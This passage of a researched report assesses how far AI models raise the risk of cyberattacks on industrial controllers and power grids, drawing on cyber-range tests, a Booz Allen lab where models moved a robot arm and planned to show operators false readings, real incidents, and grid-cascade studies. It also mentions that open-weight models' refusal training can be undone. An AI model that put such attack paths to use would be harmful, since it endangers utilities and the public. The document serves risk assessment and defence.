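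Frenos has a commercial interest in alarming results, and because it did not name the models, outsiders cannot repeat the test. But the scores might have been higher with a better harness, the software that connects a model to tools and keeps it on task. Frenos's chief technology officer, Harry Thomas, said the researchers used a fairly simple one.

The gap between closed and open-weight models was much smaller on a separate benchmark of substation tasks. It includes 30 tasks on recorded network traffic and 21 in which the model must interact with simulated substation devices. OwnYourAI gives an overall accuracy of 86.4 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and about 76 percent for the open-weight Qwen3.5. Both models are older than the best models of late 2026.

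The two results are easier to reconcile if a complete attack requires many correct steps in a row. With ten independent steps, a model that gets each right 86.4 percent of the time completes the sequence in 23 percent of attempts, while one at 76 percent completes it in 6 percent. A modest difference on single tasks can therefore become a large one on whole attacks. Real steps are not independent, however, and a good agent can correct its mistakes, which matters a great deal when it is acting on a network instead of writing a plan.

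### AISI's simulated networks

AISI, which has no security product to sell, tests AI models in cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to complete a chain of attack steps without human help. Its *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* covers seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. It describes a 32-step attack on a corporate network and a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

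Each tenfold increase in the computing power a model used during an attempt added roughly the same amount of progress, and AISI saw no sign of this levelling off. An attacker can therefore get further by paying for a longer run, though each extra step costs more than the one before.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos was the first model to complete the industrial range, in AISI's update of 13 May 2026, so none of those seven models can have done so. It succeeded in about three of ten attempts, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *UK AISI Appraisal Finds Frontier AI Exceeds Autonomous Cybersecurity Benchmarks*. Within about three months, the best result on this range went from an incomplete attack to a complete one. With only ten attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. Developers have released stronger models since May, so the rate in December is probably higher.

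Mythos completed the corporate range in six of ten attempts, even though that range has more than four times as many steps as the industrial one. This may mean that industrial systems are harder for AI models, perhaps because they appear less often in training data, but a difference between six and three successes could easily be chance.

The ranges are easier to attack than a well-defended network. The model starts with access to the network, and AISI's designers deliberately put vulnerabilities in it. No defenders try to stop the model, and it isn't penalized for setting off alerts.

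### Booz Allen's controllers and robot arm

Booz Allen, a large American government contractor, tested models on real industrial equipment in an isolated laboratory in Virginia. The laboratory imitates a factory, with hundreds of office and industrial devices, real controllers, a motor drive, sensors and a robot arm. Its network is divided into separate zones, as a working factory's would be. The models received only the boundaries of the network's subnets (its subdivisions), with no engineering documents or advice about operational technology (OT), according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set*.

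The models met every objective in all eight scenarios. One model took just over 16 minutes to get past the perimeter and start working in the control zone. In the last scenario, a model found the robot arm, took administrative control and moved it. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) also stresses that the models adapted when something blocked them.

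Other results bear more directly on whether AI can supply the missing process knowledge. One model identified a protective relay as safety-critical and worked out a possible way to interfere with it. Another found that a single gateway had live connections to 14 devices, including every programmable controller the model had identified. The model worked out that it could send commands to those controllers while showing the operators false readings. When its first attempt to change the operators' screens had no effect, it found its mistake and succeeded with a different approach.

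The eight successes in eight attempts show that a model can get from an unfamiliar network to a physical effect without specialist instructions, but they don't establish how reliable the models are. Even if the scenarios had been equally difficult and each had been a single independent attempt, a true success rate of 69 percent would produce eight straight successes about one time in twenty. Moving a robot arm is also much easier than damaging a plant or causing a blackout.

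The models wrote some exploits but relied mostly on default passwords and the devices' own protocols. Pogorelec notes that a skilled engineer could have done the same. The models saved a lot of time, however, because one run combined work that used to take several specialists days. Patching every firmware flaw might do little to protect an owner against this kind of attack.

Booz Allen profits from concern about such attacks. In September 2026, Booz Allen (2026) released a report on AI attackers together with a product for countering them, and Booz Allen's *Cyber-Physical Defense Operations* advertises the Virginia laboratory alongside its security services. The company chose the scenarios, the equipment and the weaknesses the models could find, which gives more reason to doubt that the laboratory represents a typical plant than to doubt that the arm moved.

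### Defenders, alarms and safety systems

| | Frenos | AISI | Booz Allen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | Plans on paper | Simulated network | Isolated network with real equipment |
| Starting point | Information about targets | Access to the network | Subnet boundaries |
| Defences | None in operation | No active defenders or penalty for alerts | Firewalls, separate zones and security software |
| Best result | About 90% of plans succeeded | About 3 of 10 attempts completed the industrial range | All eight objectives met |
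| Physical effect | None | Simulated only | Robot arm moved |

Booz Allen's defences slowed the models and flagged some of their activity. One controller at first rejected a command to stop, and a local setting blocked an attempt to start a motor remotely, but the models often found another way. Sixteen minutes leaves a person little time to investigate an alert and cut off the intruder.

Defenders make a bigger difference against unreliable models, because each failed attempt gives them another chance to catch the attacker. If a model succeeds in 30 percent of its attempts and defenders notice half of its failures, it has about a 46 percent chance of succeeding before they notice one and shut it out. If they notice only one failure in ten, its chance rises to 81 percent. A model that succeeds in 90 percent of its attempts has a 95 percent chance even against defenders who notice half of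 its failures. These figures assume that defenders don't notice a successful attempt in time to stop it, which is plausible for a fast attack.

Dragos, cited by SecureWorld, says that fewer than 10 percent of OT networks worldwide have network monitoring, so many industrial sites would do no better than the less alert defenders. This makes AISI's ranges more realistic than they seem, at least for ordinary industrial sites. Large grid operators probably monitor their networks more closely than average.

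Automated defences could respond faster than people. Booz Allen, which sells such defences, reports that coordinated responses, including decoys and automatic isolation of affected machines, cut attackers' coverage by more than 95 percent in tests with a two-hour limit. The tests took place in a controlled environment, and utilities may not want software to isolate industrial equipment automatically, because a false alarm could interrupt the supply.

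Besides monitoring, plants often have separate safety systems that shut equipment down when it leaves its safe range, and staff can take manual control. An attacker who wants to cause damage has to defeat or avoid these protections. In Booz Allen's test, the models had to wait for a person's approval before any physical action, so the test does not show what would have happened if they had acted without approval and made a mistake.

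Mistakes can reveal an attack to the defenders, but they can also cause harm. Sabin notes that industrial systems can be sensitive to unexpected traffic and commands, so a failed attack may still disrupt a service. In Forescout's laboratory, for example, Claude accidentally destroyed a WAGO controller. The success rates in these tests may therefore understate the chances of an attacker who would be satisfied with any disruption, but they probably greatly overstate the chances of one who wants a controlled effect on a whole region, because none of the three tests measured the effect on a power grid.

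Public laboratories may provide better tests of grid equipment. The U.S. Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) announced Stormbreaker, a testbed built with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory to evaluate language models and agents in power systems and other OT. Defenders can also use agents to rehearse attacks. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* describes how Pacific Northwest National Laboratory used Claude to emulate attacks on a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant, which took far less time than it would have without Claude.

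### How soon open-weight models could catch up

The strongest models in these tests are mostly available only through their developers, who can monitor use and ban customers. Developers can do neither once they release a model's weights, and users can then undo the model's training to refuse harmful requests. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that safeguards barely hindered its tests of two open-weight models in mid-2026.

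AISI found that the two models performed about as well as the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap had mostly been six to ten months. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) on short cyber tasks but only Opus 4.5 (November 2025) in the ranges. AISI considers the ranges weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

Mythos and GPT-5.5 were unusually large advances in April 2026. If open-weight models lag by four to seven months, the first equivalents would appear between August and November. AISI cautions that its results do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat those advances. In Frenos' October results on industrial planning, the best open-weight model succeeded less than half as often as the top three models, which suggests that open-weight models had not fully caught up in that area.

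Open-weight models may be closer in practice than such comparisons suggest, because an attacker can improve the harness. In Booz Allen's September tests on an office network, Claude Sonnet 5 ranked 15th of 18 models by itself but rivalled Mythos with a better harness, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*. Booz Allen says its results strongly suggest that fully capable pairings of an open-weight model and an optimised harness already exist, but it has not tested any such pairing.

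The price of running these models will not deter attackers. A full-length run in AISI's corporate range cost about $85 with either Claude Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could run V4-Pro about 71 times for the price of one Opus run. The extra runs would help if V4-Pro sometimes succeeded, but not if it always stopped at the same step. It got less far in that range than the older Claude Sonnet 4.5.

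In the middle case for libIEC61850, a fix takes 526 days to reach a relay, roughly two and a half to four times the four-to-seven-month lag between closed and open-weight models. An owner who begins an ordinary firmware update when a new closed model appears should expect open-weight models of similar ability well before the update is complete. Owners can replace default passwords, which gave Booz Allen's models much of their access, without waiting for new firmware.

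## Real attacks on grids and industrial controllers

Attackers have also relied on default passwords to get into industrial equipment. How much AI-found flaws would add to real attacks depends on whether the attackers needed a new firmware flaw, what they used AI for, and how far the harm spread.

### Ukraine in 2015 and 2016

On 23 December 2015, attackers cut power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian distribution companies for up to six hours. Lee, Assante and Conway's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) describes how the attackers spent months inside the companies' networks and stole staff passwords. They then used the companies' own control software to open breakers at dozens of substations, and both the software and the breakers worked as designed.

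The attackers also loaded damaged firmware onto serial converters at the substations, so the control rooms could no longer send commands. They apparently needed only access to the converters and did not have to exploit a flaw in them. Power returned within hours because crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, but some substations had no remote control for more than two months.

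On 17 December 2016, an attack on a transmission substation cut power to part of Kyiv for about an hour. The malware, known as Industroyer or CrashOverride, sent valid commands in the protocols that grid equipment uses, including IEC 61850. It also contained a tool to disable Siemens protective relays through a flaw that Siemens had fixed 17 months earlier, but the tool failed because of a programming mistake. Slowik (2019), then at Dragos, argued in *CRASHOVERRIDE* that the attackers wanted operators to restore power to lines that no longer had protection, which could have damaged equipment.

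That tool is a rare example of attackers trying to use a relay firmware flaw against a working grid. A fix had been available for 17 months, but the attackers could reasonably expect many relays to lack it. The attempt failed because their own code was faulty, and today's AI models are good at catching coding mistakes.

### Poland in December 2025

On 29 December 2025, during snow and low temperatures, attackers hit at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company, and a heat and power plant that serves nearly half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the country's computer emergency response team, compares the attacks to arson. Grid operators lost contact with the farms, but the farms kept generating electricity. CERT Polska says that losing the output of all 30 would not have destabilised the Polish grid that day. At the heat and power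 plant, security software blocked the attackers' data-wiping program.

Each farm had a firewall that also provided remote access, and anyone on the internet with a valid password could log in. The attackers erased the firewalls afterwards, so CERT Polska could not establish how they got in. Some of the firewalls had run software with serious known flaws, in some cases for long periods, so the attackers could have exploited one of these. Operators in the industry also commonly use the same passwords at several sites, so one stolen password may have opened many farms. There is no evidence that the attackers used a previously unknown flaw, but the missing records make it impossible to rule out.

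Once past the firewalls, the attackers logged in to the RTUs, the serial converters and some of the relays with default passwords that had never been changed. On the most common type of RTU, they replaced the firmware with a damaged copy that made the device restart endlessly. They deleted essential files from other devices and changed settings on the converters so that staff could not reach them. The damage to the RTUs cut the farms off from the grid operators. The default passwords let the attackers damage the firmware without having to find a flaw in the original code.

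Stronger settings would have given some protection. Some control-room computers had a different password, which the attackers failed to guess, and they did no damage there. Hitachi Energy, which made the RTUs, had added an optional check that accepts only firmware with a valid digital signature, but none of the farms with devices that supported it had turned it on. Even if they had, the attackers might have bypassed it using a known flaw that Hitachi fixed only in a later version.

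CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* describes how the attackers shut down a steam turbine and the water treatment at a smaller heat and power plant, which serves about 50,000 residents. Operators reacted quickly, and no customer lost heat or electricity. The plant at first blamed contractors who were doing maintenance at the time, and CERT Polska investigated only because it knew about the other attacks. Owners elsewhere may have recorded similar attacks as ordinary faults.

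The attackers had reached this plant from one of the wind farms, which had an unrelated owner. They used a private mobile network that both owners trusted and that a grid operator used to communicate with remote equipment. A configuration mistake let devices on that network contact one another, and a controller at the plant still had its default password. CERT Polska could not determine whether the attackers had exploited a flaw in the wind farm's mobile router. It knows of no earlier attack by this route, but found that the same configuration is common in Poland and believes that it is widespread abroad.

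AI had a small role in the attacks. CERT Polska thinks a language model probably wrote most of a data-wiping script that the attackers used at the manufacturing company. Such scripts are fairly simple, so AI probably saved the attackers some time without giving them a new ability. It also made the code too generic to help investigators identify the author. They used other evidence to link the attacks to the group Static Tundra, which The Hacker News (2026) connects to Russia's Federal Security Service. The security firms ESET and Dragos attributed the attacks to a different group with moderate confidence.

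### American controllers and water systems in 2026

Attackers spent much of 2026 targeting US PLCs that were directly reachable from the internet. *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (FBI, CISA, NSA, EPA, DOE, CNMF and Treasury, 2026) attributes one campaign, active since at least March, to a group affiliated with Iran. The group used the manufacturers' own programming software to connect to misconfigured controllers. A few victims had their operations disrupted and lost money.

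At one site, the group changed a controller's program so that it overrode the instructions keeping equipment within safe limits. Other changes disabled alarms and emergency shutdowns, which could have let equipment become dangerous without operators noticing. Attackers need some knowledge of the process to make such changes, but they don't need a coding flaw if the controller accepts a new program from anyone who connects. In a similar campaign that began in November 2023, another Iran-affiliated group compromised at least 75 devices.

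A wave of attacks on water utilities followed in late July. FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) reported incidents in at least seven states within a few days. The attackers locked utilities out of their controllers by changing the passwords and network addresses. Some utilities lost water pressure, which can let untreated groundwater into the pipes, and there was some flooding. McLaughlin's *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (2026) reported that Minnesota officials counted more than 30 targeted systems in their state.

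By 4 August the attacks had reached at least 12 states but had not widely disrupted water supply or treatment, according to ABC News' *At least 12 states face cyberattacks on their water systems, sources say* (2026). CISA later described boil-water notices and long periods of manual operation. It counted more than 100 water systems targeted in July, and attackers most often reached them through a controller connected directly to a mobile modem, according to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026). CBS News' *America's water systems are getting hacked amid security gaps* puts the number of public water systems in the country at about 152,000, so 100 is less than 0.1 percent of them.

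The utilities used the same brand of controller, and the FBI and EPA also noticed similarities in how outside contractors had set up several victims' networks. Those similarities may have let attackers repeat a successful attack. A contractor who installs equipment in the same unsafe way for 50 utilities creates a shared weakness, much as a faulty software library does, but it is easier to fix because nobody has to write, test and certify new firmware.

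The FBI and EPA suggested private mobile networks as one way to isolate remote equipment. The attack on the smaller Polish plant shows that such a network protects its users only if the operator stops devices on it from contacting one another. CERT Polska recommends that owners who can't confirm that it does treat the network as no more trustworthy than the internet.

### The warning about Siemens controllers

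The clearest official evidence of AI in attacks on industrial controllers came in August 2026. NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) warned that attackers were using AI to write scripts for exploiting Siemens controllers in the United States. The attackers used public information about known flaws, exploited default passwords, and disguised the scripts as ordinary monitoring tools.

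The agencies think the attackers were studying their targets and preparing for later disruption. The Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI at George Mason University also describes the activity as mainly reconnaissance and testing, not confirmed destructive attacks. In their advisory, the agencies do not name a group or explain how they recognised the code as AI-written. But they say that AI greatly reduces the expertise and time needed to write working tools of this kind, which is consistent with Claroty's 28-minute experiment on the Danfoss controller.

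Brian Proctor, the chief executive of Frenos, likewise says in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (Greig, 2026) that attackers are now limited more by time than by skill, and that they need less and less time. He also thinks disruption takes little effort once the reconnaissance is complete. Frenos sells security testing to industrial companies, and his claim about disruption goes further than the evidence. An attacker who can write to a controller's memory still has to work out what each value does, unless any kind of disruption would serve their purpose.

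### Supermarket refrigeration in France

Around 11 October 2026, attackers remotely triggered the defrost function on refrigeration equipment in French supermarkets, spoiling fresh food. *Cyberattack disrupts refrigeration at hundreds of French supermarkets* (Martin, 2026) cites about 300 affected Intermarché and Netto stores and fewer than 100 Coopérative U stores. Several E. Leclerc stores were also affected, according to *Danfoss-systemer ramt i cyberangreb på franske supermarkeder* (B.T., 2026). *Cyberattack on refrigeration systems hits French supermarkets* (Xinhua, 2026) puts possible losses at several million euros. A loss of four million euros across 400 stores would average 10,000 euros per store.

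Danfoss, which made most of the controllers, said that most of the affected systems were older products and that its own networks were not involved. How the attackers got in was still unconfirmed when Claroty published its experiment that week. They may have used one of the flaws Danfoss had fixed in 2025, a new flaw, weak passwords or a remote-access service that the stores shared.

*French Supermarket Cyber-Attack Impacts More Refrigeration Controllers* (Poireault, 2026) reports that at least two stores with controllers from another maker, Dixell, also had problems. A flaw in Danfoss firmware couldn't explain those cases. If the same people were responsible, a weakness in how the stores managed remote access seems more likely than a flaw in one product, though two stores are weak evidence.

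Similar devices failed at hundreds of sites at almost the same time, making this the closest of these attacks to a contagion. Each store lost its own stock, but there was no chain reaction, because a warm refrigerator in one store put no extra load on refrigerators in another.

| Attack | New firmware flaw needed? | Use of AI | Extent of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 2015 | No | None | 225,000 customers without power for up to six hours |
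| Ukraine, 2016 | No, but attackers tried a known relay flaw | None | Part of Kyiv without power for about an hour |
| Poland, 2025 | None found | Probably wrote one data-wiping script | At least 30 farms cut off from grid operators, one turbine stopped, no customers lost supply |
| US controllers and water systems, 2026 | None reported | None reported | Some flooding, pressure loss and boil-water notices |
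| Siemens controllers, 2026 | No, known flaws and default passwords | Wrote exploitation scripts | No confirmed damage |
| French supermarkets, 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | About 400 stores lost fresh food |

### The argument that new flaws add little

These attacks support a view some industrial security specialists have held for years. Dale Peterson argues that patching a controller that is insecure by design does little to reduce risk, because anyone who can reach it can already control it with ordinary commands. Ralph Langner, the German engineer who worked out how the Stuxnet worm sabotaged Iranian centrifuges, argued in *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013) that Stuxnet changed the controllers' behaviour mainly through legitimate features, which a manufacturer can't patch the way it would a coding mistake.

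The number of easy targets strengthens the argument. Rodda and Mavroudis found 68,243 industrial devices reachable from the internet, while the July attacks involved only a little over 100 water systems. Even if most of those devices are unimportant or are decoys, attackers will not run out of targets soon. They are more likely to be limited by lack of motive, poor knowledge of the physical process and fear of retaliation, and another hundred firmware flaws would not remove any of these limits.

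Concentrating on new flaws could make utilities less safe, because an engineer who spends a month assessing advisories has less time to change default passwords and disconnect forgotten modems. After the Polish attacks, CISA concluded that default passwords are a weakness "not limited to specific vendors" and advised changing them immediately, according to Manufacturing Business Technology's *Poland Energy Sector Cyber Incident Highlights OT and ICS Security Gaps*.

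A simple formula shows how much this argument depends on the state of ordinary security. Let *e* be the share of sites with an easy route in, and *f* the share of the remaining sites that attackers could enter through a firmware flaw. Attackers can then enter *e* + (1 − *e*) × *f* of all sites. In the invented figures below, easier discovery triples *f* from 5 to 15 percent.

| Sites with an easy route | Open to attack before | Open to attack after | Relative increase |
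|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 62% | 66% | 6% |
| 30% | 33.5% | 40.5% | 21% |
| 10% | 14.5% | 23.5% | 62% |

When attackers already have an easy way into most sites, tripling the chance of a successful exploit hardly changes the overall risk. Closing the easy routes at half of those sites would reduce that risk far more than preventing every new flaw.

### Where attackers would need new flaws

The same table shows that flaws account for a growing share of the danger as owners close the easy routes. In the top row, before the increase in discovery, 2 of the 62 percentage points depend on a flaw, compared with 13.5 of the 23.5 points in the bottom row after the increase. The sceptics' advice is still right, because following it cuts the total from 66 to 23.5 percent, but it leaves attackers with more reason to look for flaws.

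Attackers have used previously unknown flaws when the target justified the effort. Stuxnet used four such flaws in Windows to spread towards a plant that was not connected to the internet, and changed the controllers only once it was inside. In 2017, attackers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia exploited a previously unknown flaw in the firmware of a Schneider Electric safety controller. Their malware, Triton, accidentally tripped the safety system and stopped the plant. Both operations took expert teams a long time. AI could put a similar search for flaws within reach of many more groups.

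The Polish attacks also show how attackers might respond to better security. A different password was enough to protect some control computers. At the smaller heat plant, the attackers failed twice to log in to a firewall, but they had another way to reach the controllers. With an exploit for the firewall, they might not have needed that other route. If the wind farms had turned on signature checking, the attackers would have had a use for the known flaw in that check.

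ITPro's *Security researchers warn of AI-powered PLC attacks in wake of Siemens advisories* reports Forescout's warning that owners shouldn't dismiss OT flaws just because they seem hard to exploit. The warning applies best to large grid operators, which control far more power than a small water utility and are more likely to have closed easier ways in by removing default passwords and disconnecting controllers from the internet. New flaws might therefore greatly raise the chance of a serious attack even if they add few attacks overall.

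The two sides disagree less about priorities than it seems. A utility with an exposed controller should disconnect it before worrying about its firmware. But firmware takes so long to replace that a utility can't wait until every password is strong before asking its suppliers about flaws. Equipment it buys in 2027 may still be in service in 2050, when today's easy ways in, such as exposed controllers and weak passwords, will probably be much rarer.

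### A steady share of a growing total

The 2026 figures suggest that a limited supply of flaws had been holding attackers back, at least for software in general. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* reports that more than 100,000 flaws had entered public records by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4 percent, so the number exploited rose roughly in proportion to the number published.

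The total doubled while the exploited share held steady, so the number of exploited flaws also doubled, from fewer than 700 to about 1,400. If attackers had been able to use only 700 flaws a year, the share would have fallen to about 0.7 percent. They evidently found uses for many of the extra flaws, perhaps with AI's help, although better detection could also explain some of the increase. The share may still rise, since attackers have had little time to exploit flaws published in the autumn.

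Huff and colleagues' much lower figure of about 200 a year comes from the US government's catalogue, which presumably accepts fewer kinds of evidence than VulnCheck does. Industrial control software accounts for two of the nearly 1,400 entries in that catalogue. If it had the same share of VulnCheck's total, attackers would have used about two flaws in that software in 2026, up from one.

That estimate is very rough and probably low, because few industrial networks have the monitoring to detect an exploit. In Poland, attackers destroyed the records that could have revealed one. But even ten times as many would be a small part of the total. Most of the rest are in ordinary IT products, so the doubling probably affects a utility's perimeter and offices first.

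### What is known of attackers' use of AI

Attackers' searches for new firmware flaws are harder to observe than the scripts they leave behind. The most direct evidence of these searches is Google's May 2026 report that state-linked groups had asked AI models to audit embedded firmware and protocol software for serious flaws. The report doesn't show whether the groups found anything useful. Nobody has publicly traced a grid attack to a flaw that attackers found with AI.

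The lack of such an attack is only mildly reassuring. A group that runs an open-weight model on its own computers leaves no record with an AI company, and judging by Forescout's figures, a search would cost a state very little. States may also hold a flaw for a long time before using it. At the large Polish heat plant, investigators found signs of intrusion from as early as March 2025, nine months before the attempt to destroy data, though they could not confirm that the same group did both. A similar delay after May 2026 would put the first attack in early 2027.

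Warnings about AI-assisted attacks of all kinds became more urgent in the autumn. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to commercial ones. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure sectors worldwide since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026). Critical infrastructure includes hospitals, banks and telephone networks, so the warning isn't evidence that these campaigns reached grid controllers.

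The British agency described the attacks as faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel, and said that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen. This matches the sceptics' view of which weaknesses matter most at present. AI still adds to the risk because it also makes the easy routes cheaper to use. In AISI's tests, a full-length run with the open-weight model GLM-5.2 cost $46. At that price, an attacker could try 1,000 water utilities for $46,000. So far, small utilities with default passwords have had some protection because there were thousands of them and nobody had time to attack them all.

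## Studies of whether compromised devices could bring down a grid

No cyberattack has yet brought down a whole grid, so researchers have to estimate how likely that is from laboratory tests, simulations and blackouts that had other causes.

### How a grid absorbs failures

A grid can store little electricity, so generators have to produce almost exactly as much power as customers are using. The frequency of the alternating current, normally 50 or 60 hertz, shows whether they are producing enough. When a power station fails, the remaining generators slow down and the frequency falls. The inertia of their heavy rotors slows this fall, which gives automatic controls a few seconds to raise output elsewhere. Over the next few minutes, reserve generators bring the frequency back to normal.

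Operators plan for such failures under the N-1 rule, which requires the grid to keep working after it loses any one large element, such as a generator or a transmission line. Huang, Cardenas and Baldick (2019) note in *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy* that operators who break the rule face massive fines. In Texas, reserves can cover the loss of two nuclear units at once. The rule applies to the high-voltage transmission network. Local distribution networks usually have no spare route, so a fault in one can black out a neighbourhood but rarely threatens the wider grid.

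If the reserves are too small and the frequency keeps falling, relays disconnect blocks of customers, but not hospitals and other critical users, to keep power on for the rest. This is called under-frequency load shedding. If it fails, generators disconnect to prevent damage, which makes the shortage worse.

A cascade begins when one disconnection overloads other equipment. When a relay disconnects an overloaded line, the power shifts at once to other lines, which may then overload too. The operator has almost no control over which lines take the power. Relays can black out a region this way even when each one correctly protects its own equipment.

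N-1 works because large elements rarely fail at the same time. If two power stations each fail on one day in a thousand, and the failures are independent, both will fail on the same day about once in 2,700 years. An attacker who can disable both can do so on any day, and a flaw shared by many devices could cause far more simultaneous failures than the rule covers.

### The Aurora test

In March 2007, Idaho National Laboratory tested whether digital commands could destroy a generator. Researchers installed a 2.25-megawatt diesel generator and misused the relay that controlled its circuit breakers. The generator tore itself apart within about three minutes, and some pieces landed 80 feet away.

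The Aurora test matters mainly because manufacturers build many large generators to order, so a destroyed one may take more than a year to replace. After the 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid, by contrast, crews could close breakers by hand to restore power.

The generator test does not show that an attacker could bring down a grid. A large power station can produce more than 400 times as much power as the test generator, and a grid that meets the N-1 standard should survive losing even a station that size. An attacker would have to damage many generators, each with its own controls and protection. NERC warned the industry about the weakness three months after the test. Relays can include checks that block the dangerous operation, although engineers have disagreed about how reliable the add-on protection devices are.

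### The dispute over hijacked appliances

Soltan, Mittal and Poor (2018) argued in *BlackIoT* that an attacker could cause a blackout without compromising the grid's own equipment, by controlling enough internet-connected air conditioners, water heaters and similar appliances to change demand suddenly. In their simulation of the Polish grid in summer 2008, a small increase in demand started a cascade that cut off 86 percent of the load. In a simple model of the western American grid, a larger increase made every generator disconnect.

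Huang and colleagues simulated similar attacks on a detailed model of a real North American grid with more than 5,000 connection points. The most powerful attacks split the grid into separate islands or triggered controlled outages, but none caused a system-wide blackout. They concluded that blacking out even a large part of the grid would be very difficult.

The main difference between the two papers is whether they assume that the grid's automatic protections, above all under-frequency load shedding, act in time. Huang and colleagues simulated the same disturbance with and without load shedding on the simple western model. Without it, all the generators disconnected and the grid blacked out. With it, some customers lost power, but every generator and line stayed in service.

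The two teams also treated overloaded lines differently. Soltan and colleagues assumed that a line would go out of service as soon as it exceeded its rated capacity. A real line can usually carry some extra power for a while, and its relay takes longer to disconnect it when the overload is mild. Huang and colleagues modelled that delay, which gives load shedding time to relieve the line.

They were also surprised that such a small rise in demand could cause a cascade in Poland, and suggested that the model of the Polish grid did not meet N-1. Soltan and colleagues' own results give this some support. Their 2004 model of the same grid withstood a much larger disturbance, of another kind, than the one that seriously damaged their 2008 model. The condition of the grid before an attack evidently matters at least as much as the attack.

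Soltan and colleagues had acknowledged that they did not fully model load shedding and that their cascades "may only reflect the worst case scenario". Their follow-up, *Protecting the Grid Against MAD Attacks*, describes ways to run generators so that sudden changes in demand do not overload lines. It also considers lines that can tolerate a temporary overload, which brings it closer to the other team's view.

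Huang and colleagues used a more realistic model, so their result deserves more weight, but it also has limits. They assumed that every operator meets N-1, that protective devices work as intended and that an attack affects all parts of the grid evenly. They could not name the grid or publish its layout, so their main result is hard for outsiders to check. Even when load shedding prevents a system-wide blackout, it can leave many people without power.

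The assumption about protective devices matters most for firmware. Both teams studied attackers who controlled only appliances, but load shedding depends on relays, and the attackers in Kyiv in 2016 tried to disable relays. The reassuring result therefore holds only if owners keep protective equipment secure.

Later studies have not settled the question. *Destabilizing Power Grid and Energy Market by Cyberattacks on Smart Inverters* (2025) lists two earlier studies that left out inertia and the reserves that respond to sudden losses. One, on electric-car charging in New York, still found the attack infeasible with the number of cars then in use. Leaving out those defences should have made the attack look easier, so this negative result is fairly convincing for the time. In *Load-Altering Attacks Against Power Grids*, Maksud and Lakshminarayana (2025) modelled Britain's grid using data published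 by grid operators and found that the location of fast-responding batteries affects how well they can prevent or limit a cascade.

### What the Iberian blackout adds

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. Government of Spain (2025) reported that more than 75 people had searched for signs of a cyberattack at the grid operator, control centres and power plants. They found security weaknesses but no evidence that a cyberattack had caused the blackout. The board chair of ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, also said that nothing in its findings pointed to an attack, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

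The blackout is useful evidence because it tested real protections. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) records that the first major group of generators disconnected at 12:32:57, two more groups followed at 12:33:16 and 12:33:17, and the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco were disconnected by 12:33:21. The Spanish government puts the final collapse at 12:33:30, 33 seconds after the first major loss. Digital Substation, a trade publication, describes a cascade of about 90 seconds, which presumably includes the rise in voltage that began at about 12:32.

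Spain lost 15 gigawatts, or about 60 percent of its supply, in five seconds, according to Naharnet's *Spain says April's blackout caused by multiple technical factors, not cyberattack*. No operator could have diagnosed the problem and responded in that time. Operators had equipment that could lower the voltage, but they had to switch it by hand, and about 42 percent of its capacity was still unconnected when the voltage began its final rise.

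Load shedding worked as designed in both countries but could not stop the collapse, because it corrects a shortage of power and the collapse began with excessive voltage. Generators disconnected to avoid damage, and because some of them had been helping to hold the voltage down, it rose further and more generators disconnected. ENTSO-E calls this the first blackout of its kind. Huang and colleagues included voltage protection in their model, but their reassuring results depended mostly on load shedding, so those results are less informative about a collapse like this one.

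The panel also found that many protection settings did not meet the requirements or did not suit the grid's needs. The Spanish government says some plants disconnected when they should not have. Huang and colleagues had listed this kind of misconfiguration as a limit of their study, and it helped cause the blackout in two countries. Simulations that assume correct settings probably understate the risk.

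Causing a blackout deliberately would still not be easy. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) attributes the collapse to many interacting factors. Voltages had been unstable since the morning, a power station that was supposed to help control them was unavailable, and measures to calm earlier oscillations had raised voltages further. An attacker would have had to create several of these conditions or recognise a day when they already existed.

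The blackout briefly disturbed south-west France but did not significantly affect the rest of Europe outside Spain and Portugal. Operators restored power in 12 hours in Portugal and 16 hours in Spain, partly because the grid's equipment still worked. Recovery would have taken longer if thousands of devices had needed new firmware first.

### Solar inverters and their suppliers

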